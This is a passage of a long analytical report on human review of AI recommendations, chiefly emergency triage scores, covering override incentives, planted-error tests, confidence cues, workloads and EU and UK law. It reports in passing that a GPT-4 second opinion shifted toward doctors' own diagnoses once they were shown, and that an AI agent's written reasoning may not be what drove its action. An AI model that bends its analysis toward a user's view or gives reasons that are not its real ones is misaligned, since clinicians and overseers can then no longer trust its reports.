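| 50% | 24 | 12 | 240 |
| 25% | 51 | 62 | 209 |

The last column again counts three units of harm for a missed error and one for a spoiled recommendation, so the software alone would do 300 units of harm. With those weights, the best threshold for patients is 25 percent. Even a nurse who faced equal blame for both mistakes would use a threshold of 50 percent and override too rarely. Ideally, blame would be proportional to the harm each mistake does.

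The reviewer has the same skill and information in every row. If nurses catch only 2 percent of seeded errors, a hospital might conclude that they cannot recognize the errors and send them for training, even though they might be able to catch half. To find out, the hospital can run a simulation in which nurses rate how suspicious they are of each score, with no consequences for their answers. If they are much more suspicious of the wrong scores but rarely change such scores on the ward, the hospital should look at its incentives first.

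Nurses consider more than whether they will be blamed when they decide whether to override a recommendation. Adam Hart, for example, refused a direct instruction to protect a patient. But a hospital's override shouldn't require that much courage to use.

### Protection for staff who dissent

An operator can even out the blame by penalizing people less for wrong overrides or more for following wrong recommendations. If each mistake carries 10 units of blame and the form still adds a burden of 0.5, the threshold falls to 52.5 percent, compared with 62.5 percent at 2 units each. But reducing the blame for wrong overrides is usually better, because reviewers who expect severe blame for every mistake will be slower to report their own, and the operator needs those reports to improve the software.

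A workable rule protects a reviewer who overrides a recommendation after examining the case and for a reason specific to it, even if the override turns out to be wrong. Managers should judge the decision by what the reviewer could have known at the time, and apply the same standard to a reviewer who accepted a wrong recommendation. Some poor overrides will go unpunished under this rule.

Reviewers also need to know how blame will be assigned. *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* found that staff were unsure whether the clinician, hospital, developer or regulator would answer for a harmful decision influenced by AI. They connected the question to their place in the hierarchy and their own legal exposure. People who don't know how much blame they face may well assume the worst. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for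 clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes an American Medical Association brief that tries to divide the burden by giving doctors, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities. The association represents doctors, who would benefit from sharing the burden, and its brief doesn't bind courts or employers.

Formal protection can fail because much retaliation is informal. A manager who can't discipline nurses for overrides can still assign them worse shifts. Retaliation can also be open, and according to a lawsuit, one American insurer disciplined employees openly for overrides. A hospital can check for informal retaliation by taking the last twenty people who overrode a score against a superior's wishes and comparing their later shifts and appraisals with their colleagues'.

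### Reasons for accepting a recommendation

Many systems let reviewers accept a score with a click but require a written explanation for an override. Requiring a reason for either choice removes this difference and makes a reviewer who accepts the score look for evidence in the case that supports it. For example, a nurse who has to write "walking, pulse 80, pain for a week" has to check the pulse first.

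If entering a reason takes 20 seconds, doing so for 10,000 scores a year takes about 56 hours. The bigger danger is that nurses will paste in the same phrase every time, creating a record of careful review that never took place. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* sensibly recommends recording the clinician's interpretation when the output materially affects care, so that someone can later reconstruct the decision, and warns against indiscriminate defensive paperwork.

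An emergency department could ask the nurse for a reason in a random tenth of cases, after the decision and whatever it was. That would take less than six hours a year and would add no more work to overriding the software than to accepting its recommendation. However, the department would lose the reasons for most overrides, and overrides are the best clue to what the software gets wrong. A supervisor could recover some of those reasons by asking about overrides at the end of the shift.

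### Judging the case first

Reviewers who record their own judgement before they see the recommendation can't use it as their starting point. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and other ways of making people think before they accept an AI's advice, in a task about replacing ingredients in meals. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so an operator that chooses an interface based on what staff like may get one that is less effective at preventing this reliance.

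The evidence from medicine is less encouraging. In the heart sound study, judging first did not help doctors resist a failing AI. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested judging before and after seeing the AI's analysis, using an AI that worked well. Seventy American doctors worked on written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its analysis with theirs. Some saw the AI's analysis first, while the others answered first and could then revise.

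Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 percent, and those who judged the case first scored 82 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The doctors who judged first had scored 75 percent before seeing the AI's analysis. Those who saw the AI's analysis first did better by 8.9 points (95 percent confidence interval, 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would matter most to a patient. Judging first also took about a minute longer per case, though this difference could also be due to chance.

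These results don't show whether judging first helps people catch errors, because Everett and colleagues planted no errors. The AI alone scored 87 percent, so doctors mostly gained by moving towards its answers. Among the doctors who answered first, scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12, so advice that is good on average can still make particular decisions worse.

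The trial also found that when doctors gave their diagnoses first, the AI's second opinion leaned towards them. These doctors pasted their answers into the AI, which had instructions to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of the time when the doctor went first, compared with 3 percent when the AI did. The remedy is to have the software finalise its answer before it receives the doctor's.

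Having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the recommendation is most useful where a decision can wait a few minutes and the reviewer has information of their own. It fails when reviewers type a placeholder just to see the recommendation. An operator can detect this by comparing first answers with later evidence. If a doctor's first answers are much less accurate than the same doctor's work without the software, they are probably placeholders.

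### Showing confidence and known weak spots

A reviewer who can't check every recommendation needs to know which ones most need checking. The software can help by showing a confidence level for each recommendation, or by listing the kinds of cases in which it performs poorly. The sepsis alert in Hart's hospital could have warned that its standard treatment may be dangerous for patients on dialysis.

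The most direct evidence comes from the 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which randomly divided 72 doctors with AI training into two groups. Each doctor assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's average accuracy on standard medical tests, and a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation.

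According to the trial's registration, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself) rated their confidence in each recommendation, and the average rating set the colour of the light. Red meant the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant it was above that level but below 100 percent, and green meant all three ratings were 100 percent. Even the green light came with a standard safety warning.

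The doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 percent confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9; P = 0.016). The interval is wide, so the true benefit could be very small. In the same team's earlier trial, planted errors had lowered scores by about 14 points. If the errors had a similar effect this time, the cues offset roughly half of it, though the two trials used different models and doctors.

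The doctors received both cues together, so a hospital can't know from this trial whether the traffic light would work without the accuracy figure. The score also combines correct and flawed recommendations, so the overall gain would hide any cases in which doctors rejected good advice because of a red or orange light.

A harder problem is that the researchers inserted the errors. Other language models may easily detect an inserted mistake but miss one that they would have made themselves. In ordinary use, a wrong recommendation may get a green light because all three models make the same mistake, and the light would then give the doctor more reason to trust it.

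Errors will also be much rarer than in the trial, where half of the recommendations were wrong. Suppose the light turns red for 80 percent of wrong recommendations and 10 percent of right ones. If half of the recommendations were wrong, 89 percent of red lights would be justified. If only 2 percent were wrong, as might be the case with good software, 1,000 cases would produce 16 justified red lights and 98 false ones. Doctors might then start to ignore red lights, as the Copenhagen dispatchers seem to have discounted alerts.

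When a second model can reliably identify a wrong recommendation, the designer should consider withholding the recommendation instead of showing it with a red warning light, because doctors can't be misled by advice they don't see. The warning is more useful when the recommendation is only doubtful and the doctor can find out more.

### Explanations

Designers often hope that reviewers will spot a wrong recommendation if the software explains itself. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023), a trial with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants diagnosed the causes of breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays, sometimes with a model's predictions. Some of the models were deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.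 The explanations were images that shaded the parts of the X-ray behind each prediction.

The clinicians were right 73 percent of the time without AI. A biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The shading used in the explanations sometimes covered areas unrelated to the diagnosis, which should have been a clue to the bias, but most clinicians did not benefit from it.

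That trial used an older kind of model, whose shaded images show where it looked but not what it concluded. Modern language models give reasons in sentences, which are easier to read but may be more misleading. Mitchell and colleagues review evidence that people take fluent writing and citations as signs of accuracy, and that an AI agent's written reasoning may not be what led to its action. A reviewer can therefore find the stated reasons convincing and still learn little about whether the recommendation is right.

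A reason can help if it includes a fact the reviewer can check. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI described a patient as having a fever. A doctor objected that the recorded temperature was 99.6 °F, below the usual threshold of 100.4 °F, and the AI conceded the point. If the AI had given only a diagnosis, the doctor would not have seen this error. In the maze experiments reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues similarly found that explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when they made a hard problem much easier to check.

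For a triage score, this is a reason to show the measurements behind the "4", with the time of each and a clear mark where one is missing. A nurse can then see in a few seconds that the pulse reading is three hours old. A paragraph about why the patient is probably stable takes longer to read and gives the nurse less to check. But a nurse who studies even this short list may overlook information the software didn't use.

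### A second reader

If one reviewer misses most errors, adding a second may help, but how much depends on how their decisions are combined. EU law requires two people to confirm certain biometric identifications.

Suppose two reviewers like A work independently, each catching 30 of 100 errors and wrongly overriding 20 of 900 correct recommendations. If either can override, together they catch 51 errors but wrongly override about 40 correct recommendations. That leaves 89 wrong decisions, only one fewer than with a single reviewer, despite twice the staff. If both must agree before they override, they catch only 9 errors. An operator that cares much more about missed errors than about false alarms might still let either reviewer override.

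Sending disagreements to a third person works better if that person has more time or better information. In this example, the two reviewers would disagree in about 80 of 1,000 cases, few enough for a senior doctor to examine each patient properly. The third person must not simply side with whichever reviewer agrees with the software.

A second check depends on the two people judging independently. Two nurses who see the same misleading screen often miss the same errors, and each may look less carefully because the other is there. The street officers in London never overruled a control room decision to stop someone. The second reader should therefore not see the first reader's decision or, where possible, the automated recommendation.

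### Caseloads and the job itself

These measures will do little for a reviewer who has no time. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, human review is insufficient when clinicians lack the time to question outputs or receive too many of them. Abulibdeh (2026) goes further in *Who's really in the loop?*, arguing that clinicians' working constraints prevent meaningful questioning and that human oversight of medical AI mostly gives symbolic reassurance. That is too pessimistic as a general rule. Call workers in Allegheny County did resist many wrong scores, although they could look up the records themselves.

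An operator can work out a caseload limit from the time a proper check takes. At three minutes per score, a nurse who did nothing else for eight hours could check 160. If the department expects the same nurse to treat patients for seven of those hours, the limit is 20. A department that sends the nurse 100 scores in that shift has chosen to leave at least 80 without a proper check, even if this isn't written in its policy.

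To keep to the case limit, the department must hire more nurses, accept a queue or check fewer scores. The limit fails if it covers only cases and managers fill the freed time with other work. Evidence for particular limits is thin, so an operator should test its own by planting errors at different workloads and finding the point at which reviewers start to miss more of them.

Reviewing an AI's work can be unpleasant as well as rushed. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, researchers in Germany ran workshops with twelve students and researchers who had experience of marking exams. Participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had already marked 82 answers, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. Most started to mark every answer again themselves, but they could not finish and described feeling frustrated, bored or useless.

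Some participants took a better approach and looked for answers the AI was likely to misjudge, such as unusual ones, or for students who might fail because of a mistake. One participant who focused on preventing unjust fails had a better experience than the others in the group, while another who looked for undeserved points felt bad about taking them away. Participants also wanted to see where the AI was least certain, because that was "where they need me most".

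The groups then designed their own screens. Two left out accept and reject buttons for individual answers so that reviewers would be less tempted to mark everything again. All four added ways to sort or group the answers. The researchers connected these ideas to SMART, a model of work design based on stimulating work, mastery, autonomy, contact with others and tolerable demands. They derived twelve considerations from it, including varied tasks, feedback on what an intervention achieved, and contact with other reviewers.

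The workshops did not measure whether any of the designs caught more errors, and marking exams is much less urgent than triage. A hospital that dropped the "accept" button might also lose its only sign that a nurse had seen the score. The study is still useful for deciding how to instruct reviewers. Asking a nurse to "look for patients whose condition has changed since the score" sets a task that fits into the time available, while "check the scores" can lead to either a second full assessment or no check at all.

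Mitchell and colleagues propose that operators also rotate reviewers, train them to recognise their own fatigue and give them regular practice at the underlying task. Rotation would limit the long uneventful stretches that Bainbridge warned about, but it would take reviewers away from a system just as they were learning its weaknesses, so the operator needs a way to pass that knowledge on.

### Regular planted errors with feedback

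Seeded errors can train reviewers as well as test them, as planted X-ray images do in security screening. Reviewers get immediate feedback, which most real cases don't provide, and checking becomes worthwhile because they now sometimes find an error.

In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues studied a similar method in laboratory versions of baggage screening. Short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people keep a better threshold when targets became rare again. A triage department could copy this with five minutes of simulated cases at the start of a shift, half of them with false scores, which would keep the false scores away from real patients.

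Practice with planted errors mainly makes people more willing to report what they suspect. It won't help a nurse who can't tell good scores from bad ones, and it will produce more harmful overrides as well as more corrective ones. If the planted errors always look alike, reviewers will learn to recognise which errors are planted. If managers use the results to rank or punish staff, the exercise will add to the blame that discouraged overrides.

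### Sending only selected cases to a person

Another way to save time is to let most recommendations take effect and have people review only those where the software's confidence is low or a mistake would be grave. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends matching oversight to clinical risk. Under this approach, staff might audit administrative tasks afterwards but must approve diagnostic and treatment decisions beforehand.

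Suppose the software's 200 least certain recommendations, out of 1,000, contain 70 of its 100 errors. Reviewer A now sees only those 200, and still catches 30 percent of the errors and wrongly overrides 2.2 percent of the correct recommendations. A therefore catches 21 errors and introduces about 3, which leaves 82 wrong decisions, compared with 90 when A reviewed all 1,000. A does a fifth of the work, and the total falls because A can no longer wrongly override the other 800 recommendations, nearly all of which are correct. With five times as long for each case, A might also catch more errors.

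The 30 confident errors in the other 800 cases reach patients without human review. If the software is confidently wrong about one group, that group loses that protection altogether. The operator should therefore also send reviewers a random sample of the confident recommendations, and let staff request review of any case that worries them. The law may also treat any decisions that still go unreviewed as fully automated.

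The best evidence for moving human attention towards risky cases comes from breast screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, software scored mammograms by risk. Two radiologists read those with the highest scores and one read the rest, with the software's marks to help them. Lång and colleagues published the first results in 2023, covering about 80,000 women in two groups of the same size. The new method found 244 cancers, compared with 203 for the usual reading by two radiologists, and needed 44 percent fewer readings. Every mammogram still had at least one human reader, so the trial gives less support for leaving low-risk cases to the software alone.

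### Feedback after launch

Reviewers' overrides are more useful if somebody uses them to correct the software, but this seems to be rare. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors during development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to continue overseeing the software after launch.

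Yesil's conclusion that human oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live" is stronger than the finding supports. The finding rests on only twelve studies, and the researchers may not have described what happened after launch. Doctors could also still override individual recommendations without a formal programme.

*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends that hospitals monitor overrides and near misses after launch and give frontline staff an accessible way to report problems. In a modest, inexpensive version, one doctor and one analyst could spend an hour a month reading a sample of overrides and complaints, then tell the staff who made them what changed as a result. A nurse who has reported the same fault three times without an answer will probably not report it again.

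### When reviewers add nothing

Sometimes a hospital will try these remedies, plant errors again and find that its reviewers still make no difference. It then has to compare three quantities that hospitals rarely measure together: the wrong decisions that the tool makes alone, those that remain after review, and those that staff would make without the tool. To measure the last one, it can hide the score for a random half of patients for a few weeks, if it can do so safely. Hypothetical results per 1,000 cases might look like this:

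| Tool alone | Tool with reviewers | Staff without the tool | What the numbers favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 60 | Keep the tool and give the reviewers other work |
| 100 | 100 | 140 | Keep the tool for now and improve it |
| 100 | 100 | 60 | Stop using the tool |

Correcting the tool helps every later patient, including those whose errors a tired reviewer would have missed. But a hospital usually depends on the designer to make the change, and patients remain exposed to the error until it arrives. The new version also needs its own tests, because it may be better on average but worse for some patients. Errors will also become rarer, which makes the remaining ones harder for reviewers to catch.

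When individual review achieves nothing, reviewers' time is better spent on audits and appeals. Reviewing 10,000 scores a year for three minutes each takes 500 hours, enough to investigate 1,000 cases for half an hour each. Investigators with that much time can find patterns that nobody would notice from single cases, and appeals let the affected people contribute what they know.

However, audits and appeals come too late to help a patient who deteriorates in the waiting room. Audits are also slow. *Validation is not enough* notes that hospitals typically learn only after days or weeks, through coding or chart review, whether a patient flagged for sepsis had it. In the meantime, they can watch for missing data and for changes in how often alerts fire and how quickly staff respond. Relying on audits and appeals works much better for decisions that the operator can reverse, such as a refused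 payment for treatment that hasn't started, than for emergencies.

A hospital should stop using the tool if staff do better without it, and should take that possibility seriously. Lunde (2026, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*) searched trial registers and publications for every AI device that the American regulator had cleared by December 2025. Only three of the 1,357 had a study that measured outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions. Clearance therefore doesn't prove that a hospital's patients are better off with the tool.

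However, a lack of evidence that a tool helps does not show that it does harm, and unaided people make many mistakes too. Most of the bail judges in the American study did worse than the software they overrode. Staff who have used a tool for years may need time to recover their skills, so a comparison in the first week after its removal could be unfair to them. If the tool is bad only for certain patients, the hospital can switch it off for just those patients.

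A hospital that ends individual review should still keep some staff who see both the patients and the tool's outputs, so that they can notice a sudden failure and get the tool suspended. *From Algorithm to Bedside* advises clinicians to ask for a documented process for disabling a tool, and *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that governance rules specify who may pause or withdraw it. The hospital should also decide before launch what result would make it stop using the tool, such as two successive audits showing more wrong decisions with the tool than from unaided staff. If it waits until after launch, the people who bought the tool will find it easier to explain away a bad result.

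## Legal tests of whether a human made the decision

Many rules on automated decisions require a person to take part but don't require that person to catch errors. A hospital could test its nurses by planting errors in its triage scores, find that they catch none, and still comply with the law.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, fourteen require that people keep their discretion, and seven require that human input be "meaningful". Green deliberately included ten documents about controversial American risk assessments, so these numbers don't show how common each kind of rule is. But the main European and American rules mostly follow one of these patterns or combine them.

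### Green's objections

Rules against solely automated decisions leave out most of the government decisions that cause controversy, because a judge, police officer or social worker usually already has the final say. They also reward an operator for adding a token reviewer, which is Green's most important objection. Suppose a benefits agency lets software refuse claims, and the law therefore gives claimants a right to contest the refusals. The agency then hires a clerk to click "confirm" on 2,000 refusals a day, about 14 seconds each. The same claims are refused, but on a literal reading of the law the decisions are no longer solely automated, so the claimants also lose the right to contest them.

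Twelve of the laws and bills in this group explicitly let people request a human review after an automated decision. Green objects that this makes people the decision has already harmed responsible for seeking review, when many of them don't know about the right or lack the means to use it.

Agencies and software companies often cite human discretion as a safeguard. Allegheny County, for example, argued that its child protection software would have "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because call workers were willing to use their own discretion. Green replies that people who override algorithms usually make the decision worse, and cites American judges who detained defendants the software would have released and treated Black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same score. The later bail study, in which 90 percent of judges did worse than the software, is consistent with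 this claim. Green acknowledges that the Allegheny workers fit it less well, because they resisted many wrong scores. Some reviewers evidently use discretion well, but a rule that grants it to everyone does not distinguish them from those who use it badly.

Policies that demand "meaningful" input go further. Green finds that they commonly require the reviewer to be able to disagree with the software, to understand how it works, and to weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on the recommendation. Green objects that the policies give no standard for deciding whether a particular arrangement is good enough, and that the requirements either don't improve decisions or are very hard to meet. Most judges can already disagree with a risk score. Explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more, and automation bias persists even when people are instructed to verify the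 software's output.

Green also criticises guidance under which reviewers who agree with the software too often have not really taken part. If an agency trusts its software only on condition that people override it frequently, Green argues, the agency should improve the software or stop using it. (Green would also make agencies justify a system publicly before they adopt it.)

These objections are stronger against some laws than others. Some laws give the affected person extra rights if no human really took part in the decision. Such a law can work even if reviewers are bad at catching errors, as long as courts don't count token review as human involvement. Evidence that reviewers perform poorly is a much bigger problem for laws that rely on them to prevent harm. The EU has a major law of each type.

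### European data protection law and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An operator can still make such a decision if the person explicitly consents, if it is necessary for a contract with the person, or if a law authorises it. If the decision is based on consent or a contract, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

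The exceptions are narrower for decisions that use health data, where the operator needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A patient on a stretcher is in no position to consent to automated triage, so a hospital has a strong reason to argue that its nurses make the decision.

In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection regulators wrote that human oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Routinely applying the software's output without any real influence on the result does not count as oversight. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines apply a similar standard when a person requests a review after the decision. As the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) quotes them, the reviewer needs "appropriate authority and capability to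 change the decision".

A hospital can prove a reviewer's authority with a job description. Competence is harder to prove, because even a well-qualified nurse may be unable to judge an automated recommendation if the screen shows only a "4". To prove that the reviewer influences decisions, the hospital needs evidence from actual cases.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered whether Uber's staff had made the decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. Uber argued that they had, but the court found that their part was not much more than symbolic. Uber had to show that the human involvement was real, and it failed to do so. The court noted that Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the staff had. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) connects Article 22 with a fine of 825 million euros against Uber.

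The EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely a person is to repay a loan and passes the score to banks. A woman who could not get a loan asked SCHUFA how it had reached her score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and said that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

The Court rejected this. It gave "decision" a broad meaning and held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The Court was also concerned that counting only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection. The agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it didn't know how the agency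 had calculated it.

By the same reasoning, a triage score could count as the decision if nurses follow it almost automatically, even though a nurse clicks "confirm" afterwards. But the ruling concerned a score that one organisation passed to another, so it is arguable whether the same reasoning applies to software that a hospital runs itself. The ruling also sets no numerical threshold for how strongly people must rely on a score before it counts as the decision.

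Heavy reliance is also different from frequent agreement. A bank officer who reviews each application and one who never opens them may agree with the score almost equally often, so a court would need more than their agreement rates to tell which one relied heavily on it.

Eticas calls VioGén, the Spanish police system, automated in practice because officers keep 95 percent of its risk levels. The SCHUFA ruling makes that argument more plausible but doesn't settle it, because criminal law enforcement comes under a separate EU directive with similar restrictions, and the 95 percent figure doesn't show what officers would have decided without the system. The case of Stefany González Escarraman is a closer parallel to SCHUFA. A judge cited a VioGén rating when refusing her a restraining order, so one institution had calculated the rating and another drew on it.

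### The AI Act's duties for designers and operators

The EU's AI Act relies on human oversight to prevent harm. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for triaging emergency patients and prioritizing emergency calls.

Article 14 is mainly about design. The designer must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to do so must be able to:

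- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

The Act qualifies these requirements with the words "as appropriate and proportionate". Crick (2026) argues in *Human rights in the loop* that the requirements are useful because they specify what somebody must be able to do to oversee a system, rather than only recording whether a person is present.

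Article 14 is unusual among laws in mentioning automation bias, but its requirement is weak because awareness of the bias does little to prevent it, as the trial with AI-trained doctors in Pakistan suggests. A designer who prints a warning in the manual and shows it on the login screen could argue that every nurse is aware of the bias. An inspector's best reply would be that Article 14 also requires people to be able to oversee the system "effectively", which a warning nobody acts on doesn't achieve.

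Some designers may also lack the information they need. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines recruitment software that a company builds on another firm's general-purpose AI model. The company is responsible for meeting the high-risk rules, but the model's maker may withhold technical details the company needs to do so. The employer who buys the software may then struggle to oversee it. A company that builds a triage tool on another firm's language model would have the same difficulty telling nurses where the tool is weak.

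Article 14 has a special rule for systems that identify people remotely by their biometric features, such as live facial recognition. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

This differs from the London trials, where either the control room or the officers in the street could decide to stop somebody. In the earlier example, two officers each accept half of all wrong matches. If they judge independently, three quarters of wrong matches get through when either officer can decide, but only one quarter when both must confirm. The word "separately" matters because the benefit shrinks if the second officer defers to the first. However, EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from the two-person check on the grounds that it is disproportionate, and those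 authorities are among the most likely users of such systems.

Article 26 requires operators to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Operators must also follow the designer's instructions, monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. The support requirement is probably the most useful one for a nurse with too many patients, since it is hard to see how a hospital could support reviewers without giving them time. But the Act does not limit caseloads, and neither article requires a hospital to find out how many errors its reviewers catch.

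None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as many medical devices. Until then, a patient in the EU who doubts that a human made a decision will usually have to rely on the GDPR.

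### The United Kingdom's new rules

Britain kept the GDPR after it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards.

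Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person's characteristics, such as health or behaviour. Article 22B restricts solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, including health data. As safeguards, Article 22C requires the operator to give people information about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. Article 22D lets the government change the test without a new Act, by making regulations on what does or doesn't count as meaningful human involvement in particular kinds of case.

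The reform gives organisations less reason to add a token reviewer. A British landlord who uses software to refuse tenants can now more easily admit that no human took part, and offer the safeguards instead. Hospitals have gained much less, because Article 22B still largely limits solely automated decisions based on health data to cases where there is explicit consent or legal authority. A hospital that can't meet those conditions still has a strong reason to claim that its nurses are meaningfully involved.

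Police come under different provisions, the sections of the Data Protection Act headed *Automated individual decision-making* (2018). These now use the same test of meaningful human involvement, but they cover only decisions that adversely affect the person whose data the police process. A decision to arrest somebody after a facial recognition match clearly does. It is less clear whether a low risk score adversely affects a victim of domestic violence who would also have received no protection without the software.

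The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is draft guidance for organisations outside law enforcement, and it will also inform a statutory code of practice. It was not final in mid-November, when the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, listed the products on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

Under the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a person must be able to exercise real influence over the decision before it takes effect, and must have the "authority, discretion and competence to alter it". A supervisor who looks at the scores the next morning, after the patients have gone home, does not meet this test. Nor can an organisation rely on the people who designed the software, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. They may have thought carefully about patients in general, but they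 did not consider the individual patient whose case is being decided.

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* also defines a decision broadly, as a conclusion, reached after some consideration or analysis, that may influence what somebody does or engage a person's rights. A triage score seems to count as a decision, much as a credit score did in SCHUFA. But when software merely applies a simple rule that humans set in advance, such as a hospital's rule that every patient with chest pain will see a doctor within ten minutes, the people who wrote the rule made the decision.

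Lawyers distinguish "human involvement" from "human intervention". The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* explains that involvement happens while the decision is being made and determines whether the rules on automated decisions apply. Intervention is a review that a person can request after a solely automated decision, much like an appeal. A hospital therefore can't prove that its nurses were involved in a decision by showing that it has a good complaints procedure.

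The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, which is one reason for the new guidance.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses of Parliament, wants a stricter approach. Its September 2026 report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, called for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. The committee wrote that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. According to Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, it wants reviewers who are informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the software's output. Crick adds that reviewers also need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

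Because of anchoring, many conscientious reviewers would fail a strict version of the committee's test. An operator could meet it more easily by having reviewers judge each case before seeing the recommendation, although this did not help in the heart sound study. The committee's recommendations are not law, and according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the government made no commitments by its deadline to respond.

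### The duty to inquire when an official signs

If a British nurse or official is meaningfully involved in a decision, the safeguards in Article 22C do not apply, however much the software influenced it. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) argues that an older rule of public law covers these decisions.

The rule comes from a dispute over schools in the 1970s. The newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, decided to keep its selective grammar schools instead of carrying out an approved plan to replace them. Teachers had threatened not to cooperate, so the education secretary doubted that the council could select pupils in time. He ordered it to follow the plan. The House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked the right question and had taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister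 knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could select pupils without their cooperation.

Huq argues that an authority that relies on AI should find out whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as checking the facts of the individual case. How much it must find out depends on the legislation and on how heavily it relies on the system. The British law firm Browne Jacobson says in *AI in local decision making* that a council may struggle to defend a decision if it can't explain where an important input came from or how good it is.

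This approach has an advantage over the tests of human involvement because it focuses on what the organisation knew. A nurse can't find out how often the triage software is wrong, but a hospital can ask the company or plant errors to see whether staff catch them. An authority would be in a strong position if it had measured what share of errors its reviewers catch, and in a weak one if it had never asked for the software's error rate.

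But the duty is easier to satisfy than it sounds, because an authority largely decides for itself what to investigate, as judges held in a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. Paul Craig, a scholar of administrative law, doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests stricter review when a system threatens important interests. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because information about a system's reliability becomes essential once an authority relies on it substantially. Craig's doubt seems justified in ordinary cases. An authority that had read a favourable brochure and one independent test could probably claim to have made some inquiries, even if neither concerned its own patients or staff.

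Huq is also arguing about how courts should extend Tameside. The argument concerns public authorities, so it would be of little use against a private insurer.

### American rules for particular decisions

The United States has no general federal law like Article 22. Its courts, states and agencies have written separate rules for particular uses, and these rules differ widely in what they require the human to do.

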